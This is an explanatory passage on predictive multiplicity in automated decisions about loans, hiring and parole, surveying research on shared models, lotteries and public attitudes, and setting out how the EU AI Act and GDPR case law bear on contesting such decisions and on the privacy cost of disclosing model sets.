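The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom Black and colleagues cite, argues that nobody is entitled to have a firm choose one equally accurate model over another. A firm can therefore switch to a less discriminatory model without being unfair to the people who lose by the switch. The same argument implies that a refused applicant has no right to the model that would approve her. Black and colleagues add that the firm does not have to refuse her to maintain accuracy.

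*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) analyses hiring under Canadian anti-discrimination law and notes that legal discussion of this kind of arbitrariness has been limited.

### When every lender uses the same model

For Creel and Hellman, the moral problem begins when a person meets the same refusal at one institution after another. Suppose 30 percent of the good models would refuse an applicant, and she applies to five lenders. If all five use the same randomly chosen model, there is a 30 percent chance that they all refuse her. If each lender draws its own model independently, the chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. She can expect 1.5 refusals on average in both cases, but she is much less likely to end up with no loan when the lenders draw their models independently.

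Creel and Hellman stress that being shut out of a whole field such as lending does serious harm whether or not the rule behind it is arbitrary. An arbitrary rule is worse only because it lacks the weak justification that it serves the firm's aims. They suggest that even this justification may not be enough if the exclusion is severe enough.

Such exclusion happens partly because many firms buy from the same supplier. Creel and Hellman cite a report that more than a third of the 100 largest US companies used the same automated tool to screen job candidates. They would like the state to prevent any one company's algorithms from dominating a field, but doubt this would be enough, because competing developers often train on the same few datasets. For example, deep learning systems for medicine have relied disproportionately on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York.

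*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes measuring the problem by dividing the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' mistakes were unrelated. If two employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly reject the same 1 percent. If the observed share is 4 percent, the measure is 4. Dividing by the expected share prevents accurate systems from looking harmless just because they make few mistakes. According to Ganesh and colleagues, the paper showed that even partly shared components can lead different systems to similar outcomes for the same people.

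Using a variety of models helps a person only if good models disagree about them. In the simulated hospital described earlier, Jain and colleagues found qualified patients whom every good model rejected. Those patients would gain nothing if each hospital chose its own model from among the good ones.

Variety can also look like the arbitrariness that people object to. Black and colleagues discuss a study of 500,000 credit files, cited by the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, in which scores from the three US credit bureaus differed by at least 50 points for 29 percent of consumers. Citron and Pasquale took this to suggest that many of the assessments were arbitrary. But these differences also mean that a consumer with a low score from one bureau may do better with a lender that uses another.

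Gur-Arieh and Lee address this tension between consistency and variety in *Consistently Arbitrary or Arbitrarily Consistent* (2025). Frohnapfel and colleagues cite them for the view that variation in outcomes is not necessarily bad and can promote diversity, but that developers must choose models carefully. The two aims conflict less if each institution is consistent but institutions differ from one another. For example, each bank can use one fixed model for all its applicants while other banks use different models. This variety can't help a prisoner seeking parole, because he can't apply to a second parole system.

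### Deciding close calls by lottery

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024) argues that fairness sometimes requires randomness, and that fairness researchers have made too little use of it. In the simulated hospital with 250 places, the 251st candidate gets nothing, although her claim may be almost as strong as the 250th's. A lottery near the cut-off, like the one Jain and colleagues tested, would give her a chance. If several hospitals hold separate lotteries, the same person is also less likely to be rejected by all of them.

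One objection to lotteries is that the losers never get a reason. Creel and Hellman consider the complaint that denying someone something important by chance fails to take her interests seriously. They reply that an institution can have a reason for using a lottery, such as believing it is the fairest way to share places. That reason explains why the institution used a lottery, but the loser still doesn't learn how to succeed next time.

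The argument from scarcity is also weaker for loans. A hospital with one place left must turn away one of two equal candidates, but a bank can often lend to both. If it holds a lottery instead, it refuses someone when no shortage requires it to. It could offer each applicant a smaller loan.

The bank must also decide who enters the lottery, and an applicant just outside that group has no chance. If the lottery is for applicants on whom good models disagree, the group depends on the tolerance, which is how much worse than the best model a model can be and still count as good. The bank could avoid a sharp boundary by making each applicant's chance equal to the share of good models that approve her, but that share depends on how the bank collected and counted the models.

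Repeated lotteries favour people who keep applying. Someone with a 40 percent chance each time has a 78 percent chance of winning at least once in three attempts. Supporters of variety want applicants to have this protection when they try three different lenders. But a bank that runs a new lottery each time the same person applies favours people who know to reapply, which it could prevent by keeping the first result on file for a set period.

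### What people consider fair

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked members of the public about equally good models that disagree. They recruited US adults online and analysed 358 responses. Each participant considered one of eight uses of AI:

- High stakes: choosing patients for preventive care, detecting tumours, putting employees on probation, and selecting people for tax audits.
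- Low stakes: upgrading airline passengers, rebooking them from full flights, offering early access to an app, and removing fake reviews.

The researchers chose these uses after a preliminary study in which 199 people judged the stakes and uncertainty of 18 scenarios.

Participants read an explanation of how equally good models can make different mistakes and had to pass a comprehension question. They then rated a system's fairness on four seven-point scales. After learning that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but sometimes disagreed with the first, they rated the system again.

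Average fairness ratings did not change significantly. Ratings fell by about 0.12 points on each of the two questions about whether the system would make good and fair decisions, and rose by about 0.13 on the two about whether it was appropriate to use the system. The difference between these changes is statistically significant, but both changes are small on a seven-point scale.

This does not show that people are indifferent to multiplicity. Just before the second rating, participants had to describe how they would settle disagreements between the models. Most proposed involving a person, so some may have rated a system they imagined as having a human reviewer. Nobody was told to imagine that the models disagreed about their own case. Meyer and colleagues expect that imagining this would lower the ratings, and they suggest testing it.

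Participants had much stronger views about the remedy. Each made eight choices between pairs of options for handling cases on which the models disagree. The options were to ask a human expert, train a more complex model, keep the original model's answer, choose at random, or default to the better or worse outcome for the person. Defaulting to the better outcome was not an option for every use, since an airline, for example, cannot upgrade everyone.

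Participants chose the human expert in 79.5 percent of the pairs that included one, significantly more often than any other option. They chose the random outcome in 27.9 percent of its pairs, and only defaulting to the worse outcome was about as unpopular. Participants also disliked keeping the original model's answer, which is the usual practice, but generally preferred it to a random outcome. They chose the more complex model more often than chance.

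The preference for a human expert was stronger when the stakes were high. Some options carried a small extra cost, such as $5 on an airline ticket. Participants usually avoided these options, but the cost made no clear difference for tumour detection, preventive care or job probation. Participants disliked random choice less when the system gave out benefits than when it imposed penalties, and they often suggested it themselves for flight upgrades.

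These results count against using a lottery on loan applicants without warning them. They are weaker evidence against a well-explained lottery for scarce places, because the survey described random choice only briefly and did not ask why people disliked it. Meyer and colleagues note that people generally accept lotteries for scarce goods, and suggest that when machine learning is involved, people may expect that the system could have found a best answer.

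A preference for human experts doesn't show that experts decide more consistently or accurately than models. Two loan officers may disagree about an applicant, just as two models do. The survey did not cover lending or parole, and attitudes may differ outside the United States.

### What the EU's AI Act says about individual performance

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many systems for hiring and education. It places most duties on the provider, which develops the system, and fewer on the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own model is both a provider and a deployer.

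Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy but does not define accuracy. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the term means more than the share of correct predictions. They cite the European Commission, whose instructions to the bodies that write the technical standards describe accuracy as a system's capability to perform its task and the share of correct predictions as one possible measure of it.

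Annex IV lists what providers must document under Article 11, including accuracy "for specific persons". Article 13 requires the instructions for deployers to cover performance regarding specific persons "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude from these provisions that the Act requires information about performance for individuals, and that a conflict ratio for each person is one way to provide it.

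Their quotations omit part of the Act's phrase, which in both places is "specific persons or groups of persons". A provider could argue that it complies by reporting error rates for women, older applicants and other groups, without assessing any individual. But the words "specific persons" must still mean something, so the researchers' reading is also possible.

Frohnapfel and colleagues treat disagreement among models about an applicant as a sign that models of this kind cannot make a reliable prediction about her. A conflict ratio does not measure accuracy in the ordinary sense, though, because models that agree can all be wrong.

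The table separates the Act's text from the researchers' recommendations.

| Subject | What the Act requires | What Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Article 15) | An appropriate level of accuracy for the system's purpose | Treat disagreement among equally good models as part of performance |
| Documents for authorities (Article 11, Annex IV) | Overall accuracy, and accuracy for specific persons or groups | Search deliberately for equally good models and assess their conflicts |
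| Instructions for deployers (Article 13) | Accuracy and, when appropriate, performance for specific persons or groups | Supply a tool that calculates a conflict ratio for every affected person |
| Use of the system (Article 26) | Follow the instructions and use relevant, representative input data | Send cases with high conflict to a person |

A provider tests its system before it knows whom a bank will apply it to, so results for the people in its test data may not carry over to the bank's applicants. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore want the deployer to have a tool that works on new cases, though they acknowledge that the Act does not currently require deployers to use one. The provisions they analyse also direct information to authorities and deployers, not to the applicant. These provisions would not oblige a bank to tell an applicant her conflict ratio, even if the bank had it.

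### When the duties apply

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them through its Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. For uses such as lending and hiring, the duties would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Frohnapfel and colleagues analysed the original Act while the proposal was still before the EU's lawmakers, so anyone relying on the duties in the table should check the starting date in the final text of the Omnibus.

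A provider that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing them. Frohnapfel and colleagues report that publication had been delayed from 2025 to the second half of 2026, and that it was unclear how far the standards would cover individual performance. If the standards require accuracy only for groups, providers will have little legal reason to calculate conflict ratios.

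### Contesting an automated decision under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights directly to the person affected. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the institution must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

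The article does not list the grounds on which she can contest the decision. She could argue that an equally good model would have approved her, but the article does not require the bank to look for such a model or to change its decision if one exists.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on scores from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which would not reveal how it weighted the data behind its scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A lender and a credit agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by dividing the work between them.

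The ruling matters for contested predictions because the agency's choice of model may determine the loan decision. But the ruling does not mention equally good alternative models or require an agency to compare them. It also does not specify how much a score must influence a decision for Article 22 to apply. If officials often depart from the score, as the admissions officers described earlier could, the article may not apply.

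In February 2025, the court ruled on a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

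Such an explanation varies the customer's data but keeps the model fixed, so it may not hold for another good model, as with the advice on recourse described earlier. The ruling does not address alternative models either, so an agency could apparently meet the ruling's requirements without revealing that good models disagreed about the result.

An applicant might also cite recital 71 of the GDPR, which says that institutions should use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create duties of their own. Recital 71 is also of limited help to her because switching to an equally accurate model changes who suffers the errors without reducing their number.

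The right to human intervention is more useful. Rerunning the bank's model will give the same answer, but a reviewer who knows that 40 percent of the good models would have approved the applicant has a reason to look at her file again.

### The privacy cost of disclosing many models

An applicant can't check whether other good models would decide her case differently unless she, or someone acting for her, has access to them. A bank could publish its whole Rashomon set, but *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can expose the training data.

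A small decision tree reveals little about the records it was trained on because it sorts borrowers into only a few groups, but several different trees together can reveal much more. For example, if one published tree shows how many borrowers defaulted in each income group and another shows this for each age group, only some possible sets of records fit both. Each further tree rules out more of them.

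Hsu and colleagues tested this with an existing attack that searches for records consistent with all the trees it receives. They built Rashomon sets from samples of 100 records and gave the attack up to 200 trees, repeating the test five times. The attack reconstructed records more accurately when it had more trees. It was also more accurate when the trees' predictions differed widely than when all the trees were close to the best one. The variety that makes a Rashomon set useful for finding contested decisions therefore also makes it riskier to publish.

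A sample of 100 is much smaller than a bank's records, so the effect may differ in size there. Hsu and colleagues also distinguish reconstruction from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. They prove that if two datasets of n records differ in at most K records, raising the tolerance for one dataset's Rashomon set by 2K/n makes it include every model in the other's. With 1,000 borrowers and one changed record, the increase is 0.002, so the two sets are nearly the same. This limits what an attacker can learn about one borrower.

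This result does not fully guarantee privacy. At the original tolerance, a model very close to the limit may belong to one set and not the other. An attacker who knew all the other borrowers' records could compute both possible sets and see which one the bank had published.

Hsu and colleagues recommend that institutions keep a varied set of good models internally and disclose only a few representative models or summary statistics. For example, a bank can give an applicant her own conflict ratio or prediction range without releasing any model. The bank should still limit how many invented profiles one person can submit, since the results for thousands of profiles could reveal much of what the models contain.

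The applicant would have to trust the bank's calculation, unless an auditor or regulator checked it in confidence. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling is a partial precedent for such a check. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.
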